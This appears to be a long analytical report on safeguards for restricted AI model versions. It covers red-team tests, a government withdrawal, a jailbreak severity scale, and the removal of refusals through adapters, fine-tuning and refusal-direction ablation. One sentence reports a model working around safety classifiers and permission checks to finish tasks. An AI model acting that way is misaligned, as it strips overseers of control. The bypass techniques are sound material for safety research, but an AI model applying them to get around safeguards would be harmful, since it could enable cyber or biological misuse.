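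Even a very good filter of this kind will mostly block innocent people, because attackers are rare. Suppose one session in a thousand is harmful, and the filter catches every harmful session and fires in 5% of all sessions, the upper limit Anthropic gave at launch. It then fires in 50 of every thousand sessions, and 49 of those are harmless.

### The attacks on Fable 5

For its tests, Anthropic wrote a series of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, developing ransomware and compromising a target system. It chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Its card for Fable 5 describes these results:

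| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
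| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five more on another method | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No success |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks on single requests | No harmful answers |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

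The bug bounty, the largest of these tests, offered rewards for jailbreaks. Gray Swan, a red-teaming company, ran it with Anthropic. Participants could write the system prompt and use other tools, including other models, as long as the tested model did the key intellectual work. At launch, Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

The evidence is less direct than that summary suggests. Nearly all of those hours went into attacks on Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable but a different probe. The 2,000 submissions against Fable itself were made over a short period by a small group that Anthropic had verified. The public attempts also averaged only about 36 seconds each, although some may have been parts of longer campaigns. Anthropic acknowledges most of these limits and adds that participants could not rewind a conversation after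 a block and had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks.

The ban on rewinding probably matters most. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and each step has a 90% chance of getting past the filter. If one block ends the attempt, the attacker succeeds only 0.5% of the time. If the attacker can retry a blocked step, all 50 steps take about 56 tries on average. The real odds are less simple, because the classifier sees the conversation as it accumulates and repeated blocks may attract attention. Still, a test without rewinding can make a filter seem much stronger than it is against someone who can rewind freely.

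Anthropic's automated attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 that could rewind, tried to direct the tested model through the short tasks in small pieces. It completed 73% of them with Opus 4.7 as the target and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, compared with 5% with Fable 5. This is the best evidence in the card that Fable's filter improved on earlier ones, since the same attacker was used on all three models. But an automated attacker is only as inventive as its underlying model, and people did better in at least one respect.

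Within a few hours, red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, they had extended it, and Fable sometimes used tools to carry out several steps of a malicious task. They could not yet get Fable to complete long tasks reliably, and they were still working on the attack when it launched.

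By contrast, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests in a trial of 30 public jailbreaks, probably because developers can train their classifiers on known jailbreaks. So the trial mainly shows that copying a published prompt no longer works. The institute's experts instead developed their own attack. Researchers have also automated the search for inputs that evade a classifier. Trajectory Labs spent about five days using one such method and got answers to some individual requests, but found no universal jailbreak.

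The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two other models, released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. By then the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It warns against comparing its Fable results directly with these, because it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks in a short testing window. Still, Fable's few days without a universal jailbreak are clearly better than ten minutes, and are consistent with Anthropic's expectation that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

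### The withdrawal in June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A report from Amazon had much greater consequences. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

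The US government learned of the report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

That evening, Anthropic disputed the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The letter had given no specific details of the security concern, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company understood the technique to be essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It thought that such a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers.

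Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with Amazon and the government. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

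The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. The law firm Steptoe reports that Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

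The government's letter doesn't say why it acted, but there is a reasonable argument that it was right to worry. Within three days of launch, officials had a report that researchers had got past the filter. The model behind it was the strongest at hacking that Anthropic had ever tested, and officials could not know what else the same technique might let users do.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only what the technique produced. Finding out what else it could have produced would require trying it on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, and Anthropic's account of the episode describes no such test. The two models are nearly level at reproducing known flaws, so it is unsurprising that Opus 4.8 could find the flaws in Amazon's report. I think the evidence still favours Anthropic on the seriousness of this particular finding.

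Outsiders could check only some of the claims in this dispute. Anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison with weaker models, because several of those models were on general sale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center's researchers agree that both are extraordinarily strong. But the bounty totals and the 99% figure come from Anthropic alone. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how transparent and verifiable the card was, but did not evaluate the models.

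### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or attack types it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
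- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Reviewers can raise the final level but can't lower it.

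One of Anthropic's examples involves Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when, by assumption, no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Reviewers could also have raised the level further, because the scale allows this for a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique is narrow. If a jailbreak led a model to do the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

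By the same reasoning, Amazon's technique would be CJS-0 if weaker models could do everything it achieved. The scale therefore builds in Anthropic's main argument from June. This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, since an attacker gains nothing from bypassing Fable's filter to get something that Haiku will do. But it makes the score a poor measure of the filter, because the same flaw gets a lower score as competing models improve, even if nobody has fixed it.

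The capability gain from jailbreaking Fable is limited to what Mythos can do that other available models can't. A universal jailbreak that unlocked all of these capabilities would score high on the first two axes even if only one careful laboratory knew of it.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but kept blocking the same search in compiled programs, which attackers without the source more often work with. Its policy now also permits some inputs that demonstrate a flaw. Fable 5.1 will therefore do for any user who asks much of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June only with effort.

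The new tests were somewhat tougher. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it over 6,500 requests. Each task was to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. The team never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaks, which Anthropic reviewed. One was permitted patching work. In the other ten, the testers split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing Fable the target or the overall aim. Six of these produced no working exploit, and four produced one with help from a less capable model.

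These four sessions show a limit of filtering, because a classifier evaluates only the conversation it is given, and no single conversation contained the plan. In three sessions, the weaker model assembled the exploit from generic material from Fable. In the fourth, against Log4Shell, Fable wrote some components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, while the other model supplied the part that aimed the exploit at the target.

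Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable's help, which would make the capability gain small. That is plausible for documented flaws, and it would be easy to test by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone. The attacker must also understand the exploit well enough to divide it up, and needs another model to finish the job. This is very different from switching to Mythos, because Fable only helps with separate pieces of the work, without being told what they are for.

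The blogger paddo goes further, writing that every successful break in Anthropic's attack evaluations ran on the fallback model that users get when the safeguards block them. Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs sessions only partly supports this, since it mentions a less capable model without naming it, and Fable also contributed. But paddo has a point about the design, because a blocked user still has a capable assistant.

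Other testers got less. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on a wide range of red-teaming strategies. On 24 scenarios with a known flaw in a single file, the attacker got Fable to identify the flaws, which the policy allows, but not to write a working exploit. It then tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

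Anthropic also reran its own automated attacker on a revised set of tasks, with eight runs per model, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. It had found no critical jailbreak for either model. A jailbreak counts as critical only if it is powerful, broad, easy to use and easy to discover, so this finding doesn't rule out jailbreaks that lack one of those properties.

The model itself may also work around a filter. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. This and a related behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

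Meanwhile, a successful jailbreak gives the user a more capable model with each new version, even if the filter is as strong as before. Mythos 5.1 produced a working Firefox exploit in 98.0% of trials, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5. On a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Cyber requests that Fable 5.2 blocks still go to Opus 4.8, which managed the Firefox task 8.8% of the time.

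### What the filter costs honest users

The filters' drawbacks were greatest in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it could not yet reliably tell the dangerous ones from the rest and didn't want to delay the whole model. Even experts find this distinction hard to make. For example, scientists developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

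Anthropic reduced biology blocks in August by rewriting the rules that define what the classifier should catch, with advice from outside experts, and retraining it on new data, rather than simply raising the threshold (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable could then help people interpret laboratory results or study biology. Fable still sent requests on dual-use subjects to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers therefore could not yet use Fable for their research.

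The June episode affected programmers because the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When Fable returned, many users thought Anthropic had made the model worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group found within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had promised to notify users of every fallback, but customers can't tell from a notice on one request how much worse a long project has become.

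Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. It kept a wide safety margin because its cyber skills had grown. Its 5.1-point loss on Terminal-Bench is one measure of the blocking that remained. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, only 0.7 points below Mythos 5.2's 75.3%, which shows that the loss can be very small outside the blocked subjects. It doesn't show that the filter improved between versions, because the two tests cover different work.

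Some customers also object to having their data stored. Monitoring stored conversations is the obvious way to catch an attacker who spreads a task over many harmless-looking sessions, but companies with confidential material may have contracts or rules that forbid storing it. Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor data kept in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.2 with no data retention, so the only safeguards on their conversations are the live filters and the model's own refusals.

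## Can a user swap or retrain the adapter that separates the versions?

An adapter changes the model's own calculations, unlike a filter, which is a separate program. But the adapter is usually still a separate file, so a user may be able to run the model without it, swap it for another or train a new one. How much this helps the user depends on who controls the server and on whether the developer put the refusals in the adapter or in the backbone.

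### What an adapter adds

LoRA leaves a layer's matrix W alone and trains only the thin matrices B and A, so that for an input x the layer computes

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax).

In a rank-16 adapter, matrix A reduces the layer's input x to 16 numbers, and matrix B expands those into a correction to the layer's output. If the layer's weight matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096, A and B together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries, or 0.78% of W's 16.8 million.

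An even smaller adapter can change how readily a model refuses. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, trained adapters of rank 4 on only eight layers of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. Each adapter has 212,992 numbers, compared with 4.66 billion in the model. At two bytes per number, it would take up about 430 kilobytes, less than most photographs.

The operator can keep the adapter BA in its own file, or add it to the original weights W and save only the sum. A user who has only the merged weights can't detach the adapter, and would need a separate copy of either BA or W to undo the change exactly.

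### Who chooses the adapter

Because adapters are so small, one server can hold many of them alongside a single copy of the backbone. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a guide to a widely used open-source program for running language models, the operator loads the backbone and names each adapter. A customer's software puts an adapter's name in the request's model field, and the server attaches that adapter for that request only. The server can run requests for the plain backbone and for several adapters at the same time. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes a similar system that sends each request to a machine that already holds the right adapter.

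If two versions differ only by an adapter, a routing decision determines which one a user gets. The separation is as strong as the rules about who may name, load or remove an adapter.

Choosing an adapter by name needs the most care, because any customer's software does it. A vLLM server gives a list of its adapters and its backbone to any software that requests it. Unlike a magic token, the name of a permissive adapter is therefore not secret, so the company has to check the customer's account before passing on a request for that adapter. If the refusals are in an adapter, the company must also block requests that name the backbone, since they would skip the refusals.

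An operator can also let vLLM load and remove adapters while it is running. This feature is off by default, and the guide warns that it "comes with security risks" and is unsuitable for production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. The guide also calls automatic downloads from a public repository insecure. vLLM's security documentation notes that loading or unloading an adapter can alter a model's behaviour. The operator can also replace an adapter's weights and keep its name. Anyone who gained that power could make a restricted version permissive, and customers' software would keep requesting it under the same name.

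Rules that attach an adapter automatically can also leave gaps. vLLM can attach an adapter whenever a request contains a certain kind of media, such as audio. But it allows only one adapter per prompt, and if a request contains two kinds of media that each have an adapter, it applies neither. That is tolerable when the adapter is meant to improve speech recognition, but a company that used this feature to attach the adapter that makes its model refuse would sometimes serve the backbone without it.

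### Permission in the adapter

A developer can keep the backbone restricted and put the extra permission in an adapter for approved users. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) is an unusually strict version of this design. The paper's example is a hospital where a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. Only the cardiologist may see patient records, so the same model should answer them from different documents.

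The method divides the documents by access level and trains a separate adapter on each part. When a user asks a question, a retrieval program ranks the adapters by how closely their documents match the question. The system removes any adapter the user is not cleared for and attaches the highest-ranked one that remains.

Fleshman and colleagues tested this on pages from 21 websites, with one adapter per site and four backbones of about seven billion weights each. They gave the model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. A perplexity of 4 means the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

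| Backbone | With access to the right adapter | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 |

The retrieval program picked the right adapter only 69% to 81% of the time, but its mistakes reduce accuracy, not security, because the access rule applies to any adapter it picks. Part of the gap in the table may be an effect of using the wrong adapter, since the model without access ran with the next-best adapter instead of none. The backbones may also have seen some of these public pages in pretraining. Still, if private documents exist only in one adapter, users without access to it run a model that lacks that knowledge, so no jailbreak can extract it.

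Locking up the adapter helps with a permissive cyber or biology model only if the adapter contains the dangerous knowledge. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive, and most of the skill was already in the general model. If a company stored a change like that in an adapter, the skill would still be in the backbone, and a user who could train their own adapter to make the model willing to answer would not need the company's.

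### Restriction in the adapter

Constitutional adapters put the extra caution in the adapter instead. (Locket, a scheme for locking individual features of a model, also attaches adapters that refuse.) Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of the values it wants the model to have. Most were stories about an AI that behaves well, and the rest were conversations in which an assistant gives difficult advice. They had it write a matching set based on a handbook about careful work, which has nothing to do with ethics. They trained one adapter on each set and subtracted the second from the first:

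ΔW = B₁A₁ − B₂A₂.

The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two sets share, such as style and format, and keep the values. The model then runs with W + αΔW, where α sets the strength.

The provider can change α for each user or session. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest raising it when a monitor detects persistent jailbreak attempts, so that the conversation can continue with a more cautious model. The provider could also use α to separate two versions, giving approved customers a lower value. A user who ran the model on their own machine could set α to zero, which restores the original model exactly. In these experiments the original was an ordinary chat model that already had some refusal training, so removing the adapter would remove only the extra protection.

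One attack tries up to 75 random variations of each request. The adapter cut its success rate from 76% to about 13%, averaged over three training runs. It helped much less against attacks that work up to a request over several turns. One of them, Crescendo, succeeded 99% of the time without the adapter and about 75% with it. Even this is a respectable result, because the adapter's training included no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

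The adapter also reduced the share of BigCodeBench programming tasks the model solved from 46% to about 25%. Results on general knowledge and mathematics fell by only a few points. Lowet and Kurzeja describe the overall loss in performance as moderate, which is hard to accept for a coding assistant. They designed the method for a provider that controls the server, and did not test whether it withstands attackers who have the weights and optimise against the adapter.

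### Both in one model

A third arrangement keeps a compliant adapter and a refusing one in the same model and mixes them according to the request. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MoGU*, trained the first to answer everything, including malicious requests, and the second to refuse everything, including harmless ones. They needed only 600 instructions, half of them malicious. At each layer a small network called a router reads the activations h and produces two weights between 0 and 1. The layer's output is then

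o = w₁ · o(compliant) + w₂ · o(refusing).

The router is trained to raise w₁ for harmless requests and w₂ for malicious ones. The system uses the mixture only for the first five tokens of an answer, and the original model generates the rest, because the opening largely determines whether the whole answer is harmless.

MoGU made the models of the time much harder to jailbreak. Five kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Vicuna, an early open chat model, 46.6% of the time on average without MoGU and 3.2% with it. For Falcon, the success rate fell from 70.6% to 11.0%. With MoGU, Vicuna refused harmless questions no more often, although its answers were slightly worse.

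A chat user can't control the router directly and would have to write a malicious request whose activations resemble those of a harmless one, which is the same problem as fooling a probe. Someone who downloads the model can control the router directly. They also get the compliant adapter, since the router needs both adapters. Du and colleagues released their safer models publicly, so each release includes an adapter trained to comply with malicious requests. The risk from these old models is small, but a company should not release a current model that way.

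*MoGU V2* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) puts routers only in the layers where harmful and harmless requests are easiest to tell apart, typically the deeper ones, and trains parts of the backbone along with them. This nearly halved the number of added weights and improved the results. Because training also changed the backbone, the safety no longer lies entirely in the added parts, and a user who removed them would not get back the original model.

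The position of the refusals decides what each kind of access is worth:

| What the user can do | If the adapter adds permission | If the adapter adds restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Name any model on the server | Gets the permissive version, unless the server checks accounts | Gets the bare backbone, if the server offers it |
| Remove the adapter | Gets only the restricted backbone | Gets the backbone without the added refusals |
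| Train and load a new adapter | May be able to imitate the permissive version | May be able to override or displace the restriction |
| Run the backbone at home | Needs a leaked adapter or some training | Leaves the adapter off |

### Ordinary adapters without refusals

Some users end up with a permissive model by accident. They download an adapter trained for medicine or law and attach it to an open-weight model, and may not notice that the result answers almost anything. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) found that models with ordinary domain adapters answered harmful requests 69.8% of the time on average, compared with 1.4% when the adapters' training data included safety examples.

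They covered eight fields, including chemistry, finance and law, and trained about ten adapters in each, each on a different dataset. For each ordinary adapter they also trained a twin on the same data plus PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of safety examples. They then attached held-out adapters and sent the models harmful requests, some specific to the field and some general. Three automatic judges scored the answers. Their scores for the ordinary adapters varied a good deal, with averages from 55.3% for the strictest judge to 86.8% for one that only looked for refusal phrases. All three scored the safety-trained twins far lower.

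Arazzi and colleagues used seven pretrained models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families as backbones, with between 7 and 72 billion weights. They chose models that had never had refusal training so that any refusals would have to come from the adapter. The gap between 69.8% and 1.4% therefore measures how much safety data adds. It doesn't show how much a medical adapter reduces refusals in a chat model that already refuses, because these models didn't refuse to begin with.

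Another test attached ordinary domain adapters to instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people actually use, and the attack success rate was 54.14%. This result is more relevant to restricted versions, and the rate is still high. Working out how much of it the adapters caused would require the rate for the same models without adapters.

Lowet and Kurzeja's control adapter fills some of that gap, because they tested their chat model both with and without it. They trained this adapter on the documents about careful work in areas such as cooking, gardening and home repair. PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps refining a prompt, succeeded 44% of the time against the plain model and nearly 100% with the control adapter attached. The effect varied by attack, and the adapter made the model more resistant to one simple rephrasing trick. Even so, a user can weaken a model's refusals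 considerably without any harmful training data.

Arazzi and colleagues also built a repair network that takes an adapter's weights and predicts what they would have been with safety training. It cut attack success from about 70% to 13% on their own adapters. On 14 adapters from the public repository Hugging Face, including five made to remove refusals, it cut harmful answers from 49.2% to 34.9%. A simpler patch is unlikely to work for every adapter, because the weight change that made a medical adapter safe was almost unrelated in direction to the one that made a legal adapter safe.

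The repair fails when a publisher has the tool and designs an adapter to cancel its effect. When researchers built such an adapter, the repaired model answered 85.0% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without that preparation. A company could use the tool to clean up careless uploads, but the tool would not make it safe to let strangers load their own adapters.

### Training an adapter on a closed model

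Someone who has a model's weights can train them without asking anybody. Customers of a closed model may also be able to train it, through hosted fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer uses the result through the API without seeing the weights. Adapters suit this service because the provider can store each customer's training in a small file while all customers share the same backbone.

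In the best-known attack on such a service, Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples cannot teach a model chemistry or hacking, so its answers must have drawn on knowledge already in the weights. The researchers also found that training on ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals, though less.

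MoGU suggests that the first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses. If so, the training only has to change how the model's answers begin, which would explain why so little of it was enough.

Providers screen the examples that customers upload. OpenAI used an automated moderation system for this when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, and such screening later improved. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reported that earlier attacks either were blocked by modern moderation, removed the safeguards only partly, or damaged the model's answers. The paper's own method still produced versions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that complied fully and in detail with requests about weapons and cyberattacks, which is very close to what a customer would want from an unauthorised permissive version.

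Even with better moderation, screening may miss attacks in which every training example, and every later question and answer, looks harmless on its own. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) built such attacks in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*. They got OpenAI's service to produce a model that answered harmful multiple-choice questions, and the attack also evaded a stronger monitor they designed. This is a proof of principle, since multiple-choice answers are much less useful to a criminal than a written procedure, but it shows that a provider can't rely on checking examples one at a time.

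A customer can also damage a model without switching it to the permissive version. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. It then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. But it still refused harmful requests more often than a model trained to comply with them, so it would have been unreliable as a permissive version.

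### What providers can check

The provider controls the training, so it can add safety examples to whatever the customer uploads. In one of Arazzi and colleagues' comparisons, this reduced attack success from 71.39% to 2.00%. Accuracy in the adapters' intended fields fell by only about 2.8 points on average across their seven models. Penalising the adapter for moving away from the original model left attack success at 71.17%, as one would expect when the original has no refusals to preserve. These adapters were trained on harmless domain data, however. Adding safety examples might help much less if the customer uploads examples designed to teach compliance, because the two sets would work against each other.

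The provider can also test the finished model before the customer gets it, rather than guess the effect from the data, but running a full set of safety tests on every customer's adapter is expensive. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) explores a cheaper first check. The researchers collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, scored them on 1,523 safety prompts and compared each with the model it came from. They then trained another adapter that gets a fine-tuned model to describe how its own behaviour has shifted in each of 13 safety categories. This adapter worked to some extent on models and categories not included in its training. A provider could use these descriptions to decide which customers' adapters need full testing, though a customer who knew about the check might train the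 model to pass it.

A provider that keeps its refusals in an adapter also risks the customer's adapter replacing it. In a system that applies one adapter per prompt, the provider would have to combine the two. Adding them is easy, but the resulting behaviour is hard to predict. When Fleshman and colleagues averaged the two best-matching adapters instead of using the best one, Llama 2's perplexity rose from 2.4 to 19.5. Putting the refusals in the backbone is safer, although the customer's training can still weaken them.

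Customers cannot remove filters outside the model by changing the adapter. A classifier that reads only text still receives the same kinds of requests and answers. A probe is less dependable because it reads the model's activations, which the new adapter changes. A provider that relied on probes would have to check that they still worked after each customer's training. The provider could also decline to offer training on its most capable model, so that a customer who removed every refusal would have only a weaker model.

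## Can a steering vector turn the restricted version into the permissive one?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's activations without any training, and the person running the model can adjust it or switch it off between requests. If a single vector could switch off a model's refusals, anyone able to apply it could reach the permissive version with very little effort.

### The arithmetic

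Researchers usually make a steering vector from two sets of prompts that differ in one respect. To make one for refusal, they run the model on harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at one layer and subtract the averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests).

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

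The dot product r̂ · h gives each activation h a score along this direction. The harmful requests score 6.4 and 9.2, and the harmless ones 3.0 and 2.6. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever the score is above 5.

A new harmful request with the activation (7, 4) scores 7.4, so the model refuses it. Someone who controls the activations can subtract r, which is steering with a strength of −1. They can also remove everything that lies along r̂, which researchers call directional ablation:

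h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

| Edit | Activation | Score along r̂ | Score at right angles to r̂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 4) | 7.4 | 3.2 | Refusal |
| Subtract r | (4, 0) | 2.4 | 3.2 | Answer |
| Ablate r̂ | (2.56, −1.92) | 0 | 3.2 | Answer |

The score at right angles to r stands for everything else the model has computed about the request, including its subject. Neither edit changes this score, so a steered model can still give a competent answer. Steering can also make the model refuse a harmless question, since adding r to the harmless activation (3, 1) gives (6, 5), which scores 7.6.

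### One refusal direction

Real models behaved much like the example. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to get candidate vectors, then kept the one that worked best on a few other prompts.

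The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the chosen direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Unlike most fine-tuning attacks, the method needed no examples of harmful answers.

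In some models, the system prompt still prevented many harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues measured this with an equivalent permanent edit to the weights. The edited Llama 2 7B answered 22.6% of harmful requests with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the prompt made little difference. This protection is weak in practice, because someone who can edit a model's activations can usually remove its system prompt too.

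### Several directions

These models are now old, and later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained the direction instead of taking an average. They searched for a vector whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests and whose addition makes it refuse harmless ones. They also penalised any vector whose removal changed the model's answers to harmless requests.

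The trained vectors did less damage than the averaged direction. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unedited, 56.7 after the researchers ablated the trained vector, and 52.8 after they ablated the averaged direction. This difference would matter to an attacker who wants a working copy of the permissive version.

They also found whole regions of directions that control refusal. If b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to each other, the region contains every combination

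λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero.

This shape is a cone, and the researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Directions at right angles may not be separate mechanisms, because later layers can mix them, and ablating one direction sometimes weakened another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that leave each other unchanged at every layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these together made the model answer more requests it would otherwise refuse than ablating the single averaged direction did.

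Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for requests the model was unable to fulfil. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

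A model may also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A provider could therefore, in principle, use a probe to detect harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

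The newer findings about refusal geometry don't make an attack harder, because the averaged direction still works and attackers now have others to try. Guarding only one direction is therefore unlikely to protect a model. A developer who wants to permit only biology also can't simply subtract a biology refusal vector, because the other refusals would probably weaken too.

### Opening one subject at a time

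A company might want a model to answer a vaccine researcher's question about the Nipah virus but still refuse to write hate speech. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song et al., 2026) presents a method for this that starts from refusal directions. The provider collects three sets of prompts: allowed ones, which the standard model refuses but this customer may ask; disallowed ones, which the model should keep refusing; and safe ones, which anyone may ask.

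The method first computes many candidate directions by subtracting averages. It gives each candidate a control score,

control = a · P(allowed) − (1 − a) · P(disallowed),

where P is the estimated probability that the model does not refuse once the direction is suppressed, and a sets how much weight the allowed prompts get. It also measures how much each candidate changes the model's output on safe prompts, and chooses one that does well on both measures.

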